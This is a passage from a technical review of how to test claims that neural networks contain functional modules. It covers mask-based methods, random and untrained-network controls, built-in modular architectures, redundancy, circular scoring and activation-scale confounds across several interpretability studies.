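A random mask of equal size is a poor control because it usually breaks the network. If the mask keeps a random 10% of the weights in each of five layers, a signal that depends on one particular weight in each layer survives with a probability of 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. The trained mask was selected for good performance from a huge number of possible masks, so it would beat the random one whether or not the network contained a module. Hod and colleagues' comparison doesn't have this problem, because their clustering never used the accuracy scores they later compared.

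Learning a mask can make a network accurate even when its weights are untrained. Zhou, Lan and colleagues (2019), in *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets*, froze networks at their random starting weights and trained only a mask. An untrained network recognises about 10% of MNIST digits, which is chance, and a random mask doesn't improve this. A learned mask raised accuracy to 95.3% on MNIST and reached 65.4% on CIFAR-10. The best masks reached 98.0% and 76.5% after the researchers gave all weights in a layer the same magnitude and rescaled them to compensate for the removed ones. Networks with trained weights reached 97.7% on MNIST and 78.3% on CIFAR-10.

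*What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?* (Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues, 2019) extended this to ImageNet. Its algorithm gives each weight a score, keeps a fixed percentage of the highest-scoring weights in each layer, and trains only the scores. It found 20.6 million weights, 30% of an untrained Wide ResNet-50, that together classified 73.3% of the pictures correctly. A trained ResNet-34, with 21.8 million weights, has the same accuracy.

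They explain the result by the number of possible masks. If a random subnetwork has a tiny probability q of being good enough, the probability that none of S subnetworks is good enough is roughly

(1 − q)^S

A set of 100 weights has 2¹⁰⁰ subsets, or about 10³⁰. Even if only one in 10²⁰ were good enough, there would be about ten billion good ones. The formula is rough because the subsets overlap and so aren't independent, but the number of subsets grows extremely fast with the width of the network.

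The effect also appears in translation. *What's Hidden in a One-layer Randomly Weighted Transformer?* (Shen, Yao and colleagues, 2021) used masks to obtain a translation system from one layer of random weights. With word representations from a trained model, the system reached 98% of a small trained transformer's score on one translation benchmark and 92% of a larger one's score on another.

Given these results, a mask's success at a task is not enough to show that the network already contained a module for it. Zhou and colleagues describe masking as a form of training, and a mask over a million weights has a million on/off settings to learn. High accuracy could come from the network's original training, from learning the mask, or from both.

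Csordás and colleagues tested this objection by masking only about half of a network. If masking had created a new computation, the masked layers would probably send signals that the unmasked layers could not use. Accuracy dropped only slightly in almost every case. It dropped more in a large feedforward network on the double addition task when the early layers were masked, but a smaller version of that network behaved like the others. They suggest that the large network combined several redundant pathways and that the mask cut some of them off halfway.

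This is good evidence that the masks mostly preserve the original computation. The researchers also argue that their masks are less likely to change it, because the weights are already trained and the target tasks are parts of what the network learned. They add that masks on random weights work less well on harder tasks, but the ImageNet result weakens this argument.

### Controls that use the same search

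A fair control should give the search the same freedom and the same number of weights, but remove what the researcher claims to have found. One way is to train masks of the same size on an untrained copy of the network. If they perform as well as the masks on the trained network, good performance doesn't depend on anything the network learned. Béna and Goodman, who mainly used masks on networks built in two halves, confirmed that their masks performed substantially better on trained networks than on random ones. They kept a fixed percentage of weights, as Ramanujan and colleagues did. This also prevents differences in mask size from distorting the overlap between masks.

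The other way is to use the same trained network but an arbitrary task. A researcher could randomly divide the 10,000 ordered pairs of numbers from 0 to 99 into two sets and train one mask on the sums in each set. Both masks would then be trained on the same function, addition. If removing one mask harmed its own set and spared the other, the separation would reflect the search or memorised answers rather than a meaningful division of labour. Addition and multiplication would count as different modules only if their masks separated more cleanly than masks of the same sizes trained on the arbitrary sets. Csordás and colleagues don't report such a comparison.

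In *Break It Down*, Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023) did use untrained networks as a control. They also tested whether networks trained on two-part rules had a separate module for each part, although the networks had never been trained on either part alone. This is a harder question than whether a network separates the tasks it was trained on.

In one task, the network sees four pictures of two shapes and has to find the odd one out. In three pictures, one shape is inside the other and touches it. The odd picture breaks one of these two conditions. If its shapes touch but neither is inside the other, the network has to detect "inside". If one shape is inside the other without touching it, the network has to detect "contact". A network that had learned the two conditions separately should contain a mask for "inside" that fails on "contact", and removing that mask should harm performance on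 "inside" more than on "contact". Other tasks combine these conditions with the number of shapes. The language tasks require the network to check whether two words in a sentence are both singular or both plural.

The researchers calculated the strength of each weight's mask without random sampling, as σ(βsᵢ), where training adjusts sᵢ. They gradually raised β to 200, which drove nearly all the strengths to 0 or 1. They applied the method to two image classifiers, ResNet-50 and Wide ResNet-50, and to BERT-Small, a four-layer language model.

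Across 16 combinations of network, rule and part, the masked networks always did significantly better on the intended part than on the other. Removing the mask produced a significant difference between the two parts in only eight. For example, on the task that combines number and contact, ResNet-50 seemed to have a separate module for contact, while its ability to count seemed more spread out.

In ResNet-50, the evidence for modules comes from removing the masked weights, not from testing them alone. When the weights were tested alone, their advantage on the intended part did not differ significantly between trained and untrained networks for any of the six parts tested. Finding a mask that detects "inside" and ignores "contact" is therefore no evidence that training produced an "inside" module. When the weights were removed, trained networks differed significantly from untrained ones in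 three of the six ResNet-50 comparisons and in all four BERT-Small comparisons.

Even the removal control has two weaknesses. An untrained ResNet-50 presumably can't do the original task with all its weights in place, so removing some of them can't selectively damage its performance. Lepori and colleagues also tried up to 24 settings for each trained network and part. Among the settings that produced a working mask, they chose the one whose mask, when removed, separated the two parts most on validation data. They reused these settings for the untrained networks without a new search, which gave the trained networks an advantage unrelated to their weights. Learning masks of equal size for an arbitrary task, with their own search for settings, and removing them from the same trained network would avoid both problems.

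The settings also affect the size of the supposed module. On the number-and-contact task, the contact masks kept about 8.1 million weights in one ResNet-50 and about 1 million in another trained in the same way, partly because the settings chosen for each network started masking at different layers. The number of weights in a mask is therefore not a reliable measure of how much of the network a function needs.

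In one ResNet-50, the researchers compared masks for "inside" and "number". The three masks for "inside" had an IoU of at least 0.96 in every layer, and the three for "number" had between 0.13 and 0.52. Unrelated masks of the same sizes would have had IoUs of about 0.03 and 0.01, respectively, so both sets were far more consistent than chance. To compare the two functions, they kept only the weights shared by all three masks for each function. The IoU between these two sets of weights was 0.03 to 0.12 in the convolutional layers and 0.24 to 0.32 in the last two layers.

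Lepori and colleagues see the low overlap as further support for separate modules. But the shared "inside" weights make up about 26% of the maskable weights, and the shared "number" weights perhaps 5% to 7%. If both sets were spread evenly over the layers, chance would give an IoU of about 0.05. The IoU in the convolutional layers is close to this. The two functions don't seem to share more weights there than chance would predict, but their weights are no more separate than two unrelated sets of the same sizes would be.

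Lepori and colleagues found that pretraining on text made the modules in BERT-Small more consistent, while pretraining on images made no clear difference to those in ResNet-50. These networks all have fewer than a hundred million weights, so the mask results are weak evidence about whether the far larger language models that Han and colleagues studied reuse modules.

### A label is not an explanation

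The label on a mask describes the task the researcher chose, not how the remaining weights perform it. A mask for addition could implement the schoolbook method, with a carry from the units to the tens, or a table of 10,000 memorised answers. Both would get 100% accuracy and be labelled "addition".

In the language tasks of Lepori and colleagues, for example, one set of masks is for detecting whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. The subject is always the second word in their sentences, so a network could ignore grammar and check only that word. They point this out and say that they make no claim about how the network performs any particular function. This doesn't affect their question, which is whether two functions are separate, but it matters a great deal for interpretation, because a network that finds the subject should behave differently from one that reads the second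 word on a sentence such as "Near the fields, the house is on fire".

You can't answer the question by glancing at the weights either, because even the smallest masks that Lepori and colleagues report keep more than 8,000 of them. A sparse network may be easier to trace than a full one because each neuron has fewer inputs, but that would also be true of a sparse mask for an arbitrary task.

Masks also can't reveal functions that nobody has thought of, because the researcher has to name the task in advance, as Lepori and colleagues acknowledge. A network that divides the work in an unfamiliar way would still yield masks with familiar labels. To find out whether these masks are easier to understand than others, researchers would need a blind test of how well people's descriptions of a masked network predict its answers on unusual inputs. The test would compare these masks with equally large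 masks for arbitrary tasks, rather than with random groups.

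## Networks where the answer is known in advance

Nobody knows the true organisation of most of the networks discussed so far. If modules score higher than random groups, the network may contain real modules, or the test may be measuring something else. If they don't, the network may have no modules, or the test may be unable to detect them. Researchers therefore need to try the test on networks whose organisation they already know. It should give a high score to a network built with separate parts and a low score to one that has learned nothing.

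The Fisher statistic of Hod and colleagues is hard to interpret without testing it on networks where the answer is known. Its value is 0.98 by chance and 3.69 at most, when every module ranks first among its 20 groups. The highest value in their main results, 2.67, may be close to what a network made of fully separate parts would get, or far below it. An untrained network might also get more than 0.98. Their main results include neither kind of network.

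### Two digits in one picture

They did try one task with an obvious division of labour, but they presented it as an illustration, separate from their key experiments. They squeezed two randomly chosen handwritten digits to half their width, put them side by side, and labelled the picture with the last digit of their sum. A 7 next to an 8 gets the label 5. If every digit is equally likely, knowing only one of them doesn't help predict the label, so a network has to read both. One would expect some of its early neurons to read the left half and others the right half.

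Hod and colleagues trained multilayer perceptrons on this task and clustered the first-layer neurons using all four of their methods. To see what each neuron responds to, they correlated its activation with the brightness of each pixel across the test images, which gives one map per neuron. They then averaged the maps in each cluster, first flipping the signs of some until the maps mostly agreed, so that neurons with opposite responses would not cancel out.

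Almost all the clusters responded mainly to one half of the picture. For each cluster, the researchers also mapped four random groups of the same size, and these were less one-sided. This is expected if half the neurons respond to each side, because a random group of 16 neurons would then have only about a 1 in 33,000 chance of coming entirely from one side.

The evidence is weaker than in the researchers' main experiments because they judged the maps by eye. They call the clusters "significantly more coherent" than random groups but report no one-sidedness score or p value. Both graphs also made this result easier to get. The weight graph includes the input pixels, so clustering it tends to group first-layer neurons that take input from the same pixels. According to the researchers' description, the activation graph contains the squares of the correlations that make up the maps. The experiment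 shows that the method can recover which part of the picture a neuron responds to, which is easier than recovering a sub-task deep inside a network.

Deeper layers might not have left and right modules. Hod and colleagues describe a simple way for a network to add two digits modulo 10 once it has recognised them, using 100 neurons, one for each pair of digits. The neuron for "3 and 4" has a weight of 1 from each of those two digits and a constant of −1, so its total is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 when both are present and at most 0 otherwise. Every neuron in this layer depends on both halves of the picture, so a test that found no left and right modules there would be correct, even though the task has two obvious halves.

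### Two sub-networks with few links

Building a network out of modules is a surer way to know where they are. In *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, Béna and Goodman joined two sub-networks of 100 neurons each. Every neuron feeds into every other neuron in the same sub-network. Each sub-network receives its own handwritten digit for five time steps, and the whole network has to identify one of the two digits. Which one depends on whether the digits have the same parity (both even or both odd). The sub-networks therefore have to communicate, but each needs only the parity of the other's digit.

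The researchers varied the fraction p of possible links between the sub-networks, from a single link in each direction to all 10,000. For this design, the modularity score Q, which Lange and colleagues also used, is

Q = ½ × (1 − p)/(1 + p)

It runs from 0, when everything is linked to everything, to ½, when the sub-networks have no links between them.

To measure specialisation, Béna and Goodman compared how strongly a sub-network is associated with its own digit and with the other one:

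(own − other)/(own + other)

If a sub-network scores 0.9 for its own digit and 0.3 for the other, its specialisation is 0.5. They obtained the two scores in three ways:

- *Retraining.* They froze the trained network, retrained only the last connections to recognise one chosen digit, and measured the accuracy.
- *Masks.* They trained a mask that keeps 5% of the weights and recognises one chosen digit, then counted what share of those weights lay in each sub-network.
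- *Correlation.* They took pairs of inputs that had one digit in common and measured how similar the sub-network's activations were.

Béna and Goodman's retraining measure failed at first. When they retrained all the connections from a sub-network's 100 neurons to the output, accuracy was excellent even if the weights inside the sub-network were random. The 100 neurons carried so much information about the picture that retraining the connections was enough to recognize it. Without testing an untrained network, they could easily have attributed this accuracy to the sub-network. They fixed the measure by forcing the information through a layer of only five neurons.

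All three measures rose as the links became sparser, but only very late:

| Share of possible links (p) | Links in each direction | Q | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 0 | no built-in modules |
| 0.18 | about 1,760 | 0.35 | little or no specialisation |
| 0.11 | 1,100 | 0.40 | mask measure begins to rise substantially |
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.49 | retraining and correlation measures begin to rise |
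| 0.0001 | 1 | 0.4999 | highest specialisation |

At a Q of 0.35, the sub-networks are still visible in the wiring, since each neuron has over five times as many links inside its own sub-network as to the other. A clustering method could find them exactly, but a test of function would have to give them a low score because they hardly specialise. Built-in structure is therefore not enough to make a network a good positive control. The researchers also have to restrict communication between the sub-networks so severely that they are nearly forced to do different jobs.

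Béna and Goodman compared two digits, but didn't compare the sub-networks with random groups of the same size. A random 100 of the 200 neurons would include about 50 from each sub-network, so its specialisation should be close to zero. With one link in each direction between them, the sub-networks should be much more specialised than such groups. A test that couldn't detect this difference would be useless on other networks.

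The networks are small and the task is artificial, so the exact thresholds probably don't carry over to other networks. In the journal version, published in January 2025, Béna and Goodman report qualitatively similar findings across several variations of the architecture. They add that specialisation emerges only when the features of the environment are meaningfully separable, and emerges more readily when the network's resources are scarce. It also changes over time, depending on when and how much information passes between the sub-networks. A group of neurons could therefore count as specialised at one time step and not at another, so the result of a single measurement could depend on when it is taken.

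Researchers had already observed that a divided architecture can lead to divided functions. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, has two branches in its first layers because its designers trained it on two processors. They noticed that detectors for black-and-white patterns gathered in one branch and colour detectors in the other. In *Branch Specialization*, Voss, Goh and colleagues (2021) found the same division when they retrained AlexNet, and clearer examples in InceptionV1, another image classifier. In one InceptionV1 layer, all nine detectors for black-and-white versus colour are in a branch that contains only 32 of the layer's 256 neurons. They put the probability of this happening by chance at less than one in 100 million.

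That calculation effectively compares the branch with random groups, since it gives the chance that 32 neurons drawn at random from the layer would include all nine detectors. However, the researchers chose their examples after looking, and the branch also uses larger grids of weights than the others. They argue that grid size isn't the whole explanation, because the corresponding branch of the next layer has the same grid size but specialises in curves. In AlexNet's later layers, the specialisation was so subtle that they could not rule out seeing patterns in noise.

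### Networks trained to be modular

Instead of fixing the links, researchers can reward a network during training for keeping its parts separate. Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, divided the neurons on each side of a layer's weights into blocks of equal size, four in most experiments, before training. They then measured what share C of the squared weights lay inside the blocks and trained the network to minimise

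L − λC

where L is the ordinary error and λ sets how much separation counts. The choice of blocks was arbitrary, so any connection between a block and a job has to come from the training.

This easily produced the structure. In Pythia-70m, a small language model, four clusters contained 24% of the squared weights before fine-tuning, about the 25% expected for arbitrary clusters, and 97% afterward. The researchers then switched off all but one block to test whether it was sufficient for a task, or switched off only that block to test whether it was necessary.

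Golechha and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 with a reward for modularity, and some of its blocks clearly served particular classes. One was both sufficient and necessary for recognising trucks. But when they tested arbitrary blocks the same way in a network trained without the reward, those also specialised in certain classes. Specialisation alone therefore doesn't show that modular training worked, because even an arbitrary quarter of a layer can look specialised if a researcher switches it on and off and looks for the classes it affects most.

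They found even less specialisation in language models. When they fine-tuned Gemma, one of Google's open models, on questions from several areas of chemistry, the blocks didn't specialise by area in either the modular or the ordinary version. In GPT-2 trained for modularity, no single block was enough to get the right answer for 80% of the examples. The paper also reports how many examples depend on one, two, three or four blocks, but it explains these counts in opposite ways in the main text and an appendix, so the counts can't support a conclusion about specialisation.

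Golechha and colleagues measured interpretability by the size of circuits, which are the connections that remain after an automatic procedure removes everything unnecessary for one class. In ordinary CIFAR-10 networks, the circuits had on average 61% more parameters, which makes the circuits of the modular networks about 38% smaller. The reward itself can't explain much of this by removing connections. According to the researchers, the links between blocks make up less than 0.4% of the network. (Their count of 1,024 links looks like the number inside the blocks. Four equal blocks in a layer with 64 neurons on each side would leave 3,072 links between them, but that is still only about 1%.)

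A smaller circuit takes less time to trace, but the study didn't compare how hard circuits from the two kinds of network are to explain. The researchers conclude that their modules didn't bring the expected benefits for interpretability, and suspect the blocks may have been the wrong size for the jobs in the network. Another possible reason is that the reward acts on one set of weights at a time, so unless the blocks line up from layer to layer, the network can mix their signals again in the next layer.

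The control groups matched the modules in size but came from a different network. To isolate the effect of the boundaries, one would also draw random groups from the modular network. Each random quarter of the layer would contain about a quarter of every block. If removing these groups affected the classes as unevenly as removing whole blocks did, the boundaries would exist in the weights but would not matter to the network's function.

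Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025), in *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, had more success in much simpler networks, which they trained by reinforcement learning to choose actions that lead to rewards. Their method builds on Brain-Inspired Modular Training (Liu, Gan and Tegmark, 2023), which gives every neuron a position in space and penalises long connections more than short ones. It also lets neurons swap places from time to time if this lowers the penalty. Soligo and colleagues say the earlier work aimed to make diagrams of networks easier to interpret, and showed that structure became visible in networks that had learned tasks such as mathematical formulae. A person has to look at the diagram to find that structure.

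Soligo and colleagues made the penalty grow with the logarithm of one plus the weight's size. Ignoring distance, a standard penalty is 2 for either two weights of size 1 or one weight of size 2. The logarithmic penalty is 2 × ln 2 ≈ 1.39 for the two weights and ln 3 ≈ 1.10 for the single weight, so training favours a few strong connections. The networks had two hidden layers of 32 neurons and controlled an agent that had to avoid obstacles or reach the correct key on a small grid. As the penalty increased, the networks separated into one module for each axis of movement, such as left-right or up-down.

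To check the modules' functions, the researchers changed the weights of one module at a time and watched the agent for 10,000 episodes. Setting all of a module's weights to −50, which in effect disables it, reduced movement along the expected direction by 83% in one network and 95% in another. Reversing the signs of the weights caused the agent to make wrong moves rather than fewer moves. In the key task, one module's actions normally led to 37 successes for every failure, but after the reversal they led to 103 failures for every success.

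These effects are impressive, and "moves the agent up and down" is easy to understand. But the paper's main text reports no random groups of equal size for comparison. If a module includes the connections into the output neurons for "up" and "down", the intervention's large negative weights could suppress those actions directly, regardless of what the hidden neurons compute. A stricter test would leave the output connections unchanged, disable only the module's hidden neurons, and compare the result with disabling the same number of random hidden neurons.

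The functions were less separate in a key-task network with a weaker penalty. Disabling one module reduced up and down movements by 91%, while disabling the other reduced left and right movements by only 42%. At the point where modules appeared, the agent's success rate had fallen by 11% to 13% in the obstacle tasks, but by less than 1% in the key task. Soligo and colleagues acknowledge that the field lacks good measures of interpretability and suggest user studies.

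Even so, these small networks would be good positive controls for Hod and colleagues' test. Their modules are visible in the weights, and changing them has effects that people can name. If the modules didn't rank well above random groups on importance and coherence, the problem would probably be with the measures.

### Networks that have learned nothing

An untrained network has random weights, so any score it gets comes from the data, the architecture or the scoring method, not from anything learned. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) used untrained networks as a control for sparse autoencoders, the auxiliary networks that extract features from a layer's activations.

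They worked with Pythia models that have between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, and compared the trained version of each model with four others:

- the model as it was before any training;
- a version with every set of weights replaced by random numbers of the same mean and variance;
- a version randomised in the same way, except that it kept the learned vectors that represent tokens (words or pieces of words) at the input and output;
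- the trained model with fresh random noise in place of its input vectors, so that the same word looked different every time.

The version with noise at the input was a check on the score, which should drop to chance when the input has no consistent structure.

For each version, they trained autoencoders at several layers on 100 million tokens of text and picked 100 features at random from each autoencoder. Llama 3.1, a language model with 70 billion parameters, was given passages in which a feature was active and wrote an explanation of the feature. It was then given the explanation and new passages with some tokens marked, and predicted whether the marked tokens were the ones that activated the feature. The score is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for perfect answers.

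In the largest model, the results for the trained version and the three randomised ones overlapped, while those for the version with noise were close to chance. The other models showed the same broad pattern, though the randomised versions scored relatively low in the smallest ones. Those low scores fit earlier work that found a clear difference between trained and random single-layer transformers. The results did not change substantially when Heap and colleagues varied the size of the autoencoders, trained some of them on a billion tokens, or repeated the experiment on the smallest model with five random seeds.

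The explanation seems to be that random weights don't erase the structure of the text. The word "papers" enters the network as the same vector each time, and the layers transform this vector without making it unrecognisable. An autoencoder can then find a feature that is active on "papers" and almost nothing else. Such a feature is easy to describe and predict. Feeding in noise destroys the regularity in the input, and the score falls.

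To detect such features, Heap and colleagues computed the entropy of each feature's activation over different tokens, which is 0 for a feature that responds to a single token and higher for one that responds to many. The entropy rose from layer to layer in the trained models. In the randomised models, it was generally lower and didn't rise in the same way. Only the trained model had a noticeable group of features that were active on many different tokens and still had accurate explanations. So training made a difference that the average score didn't show. Heap and colleagues don't claim that autoencoders find nothing meaningful in trained models.

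They tested single features, not groups of neurons, so their result doesn't show that automatic scores for modules fail in the same way, though they probably do. Suppose a clustering method groups neurons that all respond to the same word, and a language model labels the group correctly. The label would be just as accurate in a network that had never been trained. A good label shows that people can describe when the group is active, but not that the group performs a learned sub-task.

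Comparing modules with random groups from the same network doesn't solve this problem. Suppose that modules in a trained network get an average score of 0.80 and random groups get 0.70. The modules are easier to describe, but if the same procedure gives 0.78 and 0.68 in an untrained copy, the advantage is 0.10 in both networks, so training didn't produce it. A clearly larger advantage in the trained network would be evidence of learned modules. Researchers who score modules automatically should therefore report the average scores of modules and random groups in both the trained network and an untrained copy.

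The same applies to the visualisation score. Even in an untrained network, some neurons have similar weights by chance, and activation-based clustering will tend to group them, which gives modules an advantage over random groups. The size of this advantage in the networks that Hod and colleagues used is unknown, but it would take little effort to measure.

How the weights are randomised also matters. In Heap and colleagues' experiments, randomised models that kept the mean and variance of the trained weights resembled the trained model more than its own initial state did, probably because training changes the overall size of the weights. A control that doesn't preserve this size could make a method look better than it is. Filan and colleagues' shuffled networks preserve it exactly.

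Ablation needs another kind of negative control, because an untrained classifier has almost no accuracy to lose. The networks that Filan trained to memorise random labels would work better, because they can lose accuracy on the images they memorised but presumably have no recognisable sub-tasks. If their modules were as important, relative to random groups, as those of a network trained on photographs, importance would be little help in judging whether a module is worth trying to understand.

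## What equal size leaves uncontrolled

A random group comes from the same layer as the module and has the same number of neurons, but the two can differ in many other ways. The module might consist of near-copies of one neuron, or of neurons with unusually large activations. Either could make the module appear more interpretable than the random groups even if it has no sub-task of its own.

### Near-copies

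*Detecting Modularity in Deep Neural Networks* (Hod, Casper and colleagues, 2021), another version of the paper on local specialisation, has an appendix on redundant neurons, which have similar weights and activations. Hod and colleagues accept that their clustering will probably group such neurons together. The group would then be coherent and perhaps important, but less interesting than a group whose neurons each contribute something different to a sub-task.

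Near-copies look coherent because any image that excites one of them excites them all. They can also look important. Suppose a layer of 40 neurons detects ten features, with four copies of each detector. Removing a module made of all four copies of one detector deletes that feature. A random group of four neurons contains every copy of some detector only about once in 9,000 draws, so removing one nearly always leaves the network with at least one copy of each detector. Removing the module therefore does far more damage than removing a random group, even though the module computes nothing that a single neuron doesn't.

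Such a module really is easier to understand than a random group. The trouble is that a researcher would have learned just as much by looking at one of its neurons, so the grouping has added nothing. One way to detect this is to calculate a group's effective size:

effective size = n² / Σᵢⱼ rᵢⱼ²

Here n is the number of neurons, rᵢⱼ is the correlation between the activations of neurons i and j, and the sum includes each neuron's correlation of 1 with itself. Ten neurons have an effective size of 10 if they are uncorrelated and 1 if they are exact copies of each other. Their effective size is 1.2 if every pair has a correlation of 0.9, and 5.5 if every pair has a correlation of 0.3.

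Hod and colleagues give two reasons for thinking that redundancy doesn't fully explain their results. One is that clustering by activations should find redundant neurons better than clustering by weights does, yet its groups are not reliably more important or coherent. This is true of importance, and of coherence in the ImageNet networks. But it isn't true of coherence in the CIFAR-10 networks, where the Fisher statistics for the visualisation score are 2.34 and 2.67 with activations and 1.46 and 1.00 with weights. The argument therefore fails for the networks in which modules have by far their largest advantage.

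Even where the two graphs give similar scores, the argument isn't conclusive, because clustering by weights also groups copies together. Two exact copies have the same incoming weights, so they have the same edges to the previous layer. But the weight graph ignores signs, so it mixes copies with other neurons. For example, a neuron that computes colour plus outline has the same incoming edges as one that computes colour minus outline. It is therefore reasonable to expect fewer copies in weight-based groups, but not none.

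The other reason comes from CIFAR-10 networks trained without dropout or a penalty on large weights. Hod and colleagues expect these to have less redundancy, because dropout encourages a network to store the same information in several neurons. Doimo and colleagues (2022) provide independent support in *Redundant Representations Help Generalization in Wide Neural Networks*. They found that neurons in the last hidden layer of several convolutional networks tend to split into groups that carry identical information and differ only by independent noise. They saw this only when the layer was wide enough, the training was regularised and the network made no errors on its training data. If redundancy explained the modules' high scores, the scores should be lower in the unregularised networks, but Hod and colleagues report that they are often higher.

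Their evidence for this is unreliable because it depends on the sixteen numbers that are reported as both ablation and visualisation results. *Structure and Representation in Neural Networks* reprints these numbers without a correction. The numbers seem to belong to the visualisation test, because their standard errors are small.

If the figures do belong to the visualisation test, the comparison supports the opposite conclusion for activation-based groups:

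| Grouping | Score effect, regularised | Score effect, unregularised |
|---|---|---|
| weights, whole network | 0.871 | 1.033 |
| weights, by layer | 1.013 | 0.994 |
| activations, whole network | 1.327 | 1.032 |
| activations, by layer | 1.379 | 1.049 |

With regularisation, activation-based groups score about 97% and 122% above their random groups, the largest difference between modules and random groups in the study. Without it, their advantage is about 7% and 10%, as we would expect if most of the advantage with regularisation came from near-copies. This explanation is obvious and mundane, but the drop doesn't prove it. Removing the regularisation changes more than the number of copies, and redundancy doesn't explain why the scores of network-wide weight clusters went up.

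If the figures belong to the ablation test instead, ablating modules does slightly more damage, relative to ablating random groups, in unregularised networks than in regularised ones. That would support the case for importance but leave no evidence about coherence. Rerunning either test on the unregularised networks would settle which test the figures belong to.

### Scoring a group on what selected it

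Activation-based groups have an advantage on the visualisation score, because the clustering selects neurons that respond together. In convolutional networks, the selection and the score are even more closely related, because both use the sum of absolute activations in each channel's map. Hod and colleagues correlate these sums across images to build the activation graph, and total them to get the visualisation score.

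One of the two problems called circularity here is the reuse of chance patterns. Two unrelated neurons will have a small correlation in any finite set of images, and if the same images are used to group the neurons and to score the groups, the score will include that chance correlation. But with 1,000 images it is typically only about 0.03, and scoring the groups on new images, as Hod and colleagues did for ablation, removes the problem.

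The other problem is measuring the same property twice, once to form the groups and again to score them. Using new images doesn't fix this, because neurons that respond together on one set of photographs will normally respond together on another. A high score then confirms that the clustering worked as intended, but it isn't further evidence that the group has a function.

Selecting groups by their activations doesn't always raise the score, though. In the small convolutional networks, activation-based groups scored below random groups. This may be because the graph uses squared correlations. Suppose two channels have a correlation of −0.8, so images with a high total for one usually have a low total for the other. The edge between them still has a strength of 0.64, so clustering may well put them together, even though an image that excites both will be hard to find. This explanation is only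 a guess, but it shows that a circular test can also produce low scores because of how the groups were selected, so a low score is no more trustworthy than a high one.

Even groups found by clustering weights, without using activations, aren't fully independent of the score, because a neuron's weights determine what it responds to. A more demanding test would select groups by one aspect of their behaviour and score them on another. For example, it could check whether neurons grouped by their responses to images also affect the output in similar ways. Lange and colleagues found little agreement between groupings based on these two aspects, so many groups would presumably fail. A group of colour detectors that contribute to several different decisions would also fail, even though a person could easily say what the group detects. The choice of test therefore depends on what the researcher wants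 to claim.

### Neurons with large activations

The visualisation score sums raw activations, so it depends on how large each neuron's activations can get. For example, a group of ten unrelated neurons might each have a maximum activation of 3. No image maximises them all, and the best compromise drives each to 40% of its maximum, or 1.2, for a total score of 12. Another ten neurons might all respond to the same feature but have a maximum of only 1 each. One image can drive all ten to that maximum, but their total score is only 10.

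| | Unrelated neurons | Related neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum of each neuron | 3 | 1 |
| Activation on the group's image | 1.2 | 1 |
| Visualisation score | 12 | 10 |
| Score after dividing by each maximum | 4 | 10 |

The unrelated group wins on the raw score. Dividing each activation by the neuron's own maximum reverses the order.

The size of a neuron's activations is partly arbitrary, because a ReLU network can be rescaled without changing what it computes. The same rescaling can change the network's n-cut. If we multiply the related neurons' incoming weights and biases by 3 and divide their outgoing weights by 3, their raw score rises from 10 to 30, well above the unrelated neurons' score. Ablation doesn't have this weakness, because removing a neuron removes the same contribution however it is split between activation and outgoing weights.

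Scale would do no harm if it varied randomly between modules. But clustering by weights can easily sort neurons by scale, since large incoming weights produce both strong edges and large activations. Suppose a layer has 40 neurons that have nothing to do with one another. Half of them add 3 to the score of any group they join, and the other half add 1. A clustering method sorts them into four groups of ten, two with only large neurons and two with only small ones. Random groups score 20 on average, while the modules score 30, 30, 10 and 10. The large groups practically always rank first among 20 and the small ones last, so the results are

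F = (3.69 + 0.03)/2 ≈ 1.86

effect = (1.20 + 0.67)/2 ≈ 0.93

This layer contains no functional groups, but its Fisher statistic is nearly twice the chance value. In the CIFAR-10 networks, network-wide clustering by weights also produced a high Fisher statistic with an effect measure below 1. *Structure and Representation in Neural Networks* notes that this combination is consistent with percentiles concentrated at both ends of the ranking. A few specialised groups could cause that, but so could sorting by scale.

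When groups differ in size, an effect measure above 1 doesn't rule out scale as the explanation either. For example, a layer of 64 unrelated neurons could have three modules of four neurons, with each neuron contributing 3 to the score, and one module of 52 neurons, with each contributing 1. The small modules would each score more than twice the average for random groups of their size, the big one would score about 27% below its own random average, and the average effect would be 1.24. The largest visualisation effect in the ImageNet networks was 1.099. Hod and colleagues did not normalise the score, so we can't tell whether scale accounts for any of those results.

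Normalising it is simple. For each neuron i, make an image xᵢ that excites that neuron alone. For a group G of n neurons, make one image x that maximises

C(G) = (1/n) Σᵢ |aᵢ(x)| / |aᵢ(xᵢ)|

C(G) averages each neuron's activation as a fraction of its own maximum. It is 0.4 for the unrelated neurons in the first example and 1 for the related ones, and multiplying a neuron's activations by a constant doesn't change it. The optimisation has to use the normalised sum as well. Otherwise the image will be optimised mainly for the neurons with the largest activations, and dividing afterwards won't correct that. This method requires one extra optimised image per neuron, which later comparisons can reuse.

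### What to match and what to leave free

Activation size is one of several properties that could differ between modules and random groups. Removing neurons with strong connections tends to do more damage, as does replacing the activations of highly active neurons with zero. Some neurons are also easier to interpret than others. A module might contain detectors for wheels, fur and printed text, and people would find each one clear even though the three have nothing in common.

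The random groups can be matched to the module on these properties as well as on size, but matching them on everything would be a mistake. If we required random groups to have the same correlations between their neurons as the module, we would be comparing the module with other groups of neurons that respond together, some of which may be parts of real modules. If we then found no difference, we would learn little about whether the module was real.

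A control group can match a module on properties of single neurons or on relations between neurons. To call a group a module is to say that its neurons belong together. If we swap each neuron for another of similar activation size, average activity and connection strength, we keep these individual properties similar but break up whatever relation the neurons had. If the module still scores higher than the control group, the relation is probably responsible. Correlated responses and shared inputs are themselves relations, and often the ones that make a group a module, so matching on them removes part of the effect we are looking for. Matching on them does make sense for a narrower question, such as whether a complicated clustering method finds anything that simple correlation would miss.

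Interpretability of single neurons is harder to classify. Suppose people can describe 80% of modules correctly, compared with 60% of ordinary random groups and 75% of random groups whose neurons are individually as clear as those in the modules. Then 15 points of the 20-point advantage come from selecting clear neurons, and 5 come from how the neurons fit together. All 20 points matter to someone who only wants to know which groups to study first, because the clustering has saved them effort, but only the 5 points matter to someone who wants to know whether the network is made of modules. Both comparisons are worth reporting, as long as it is clear which question each one addresses.

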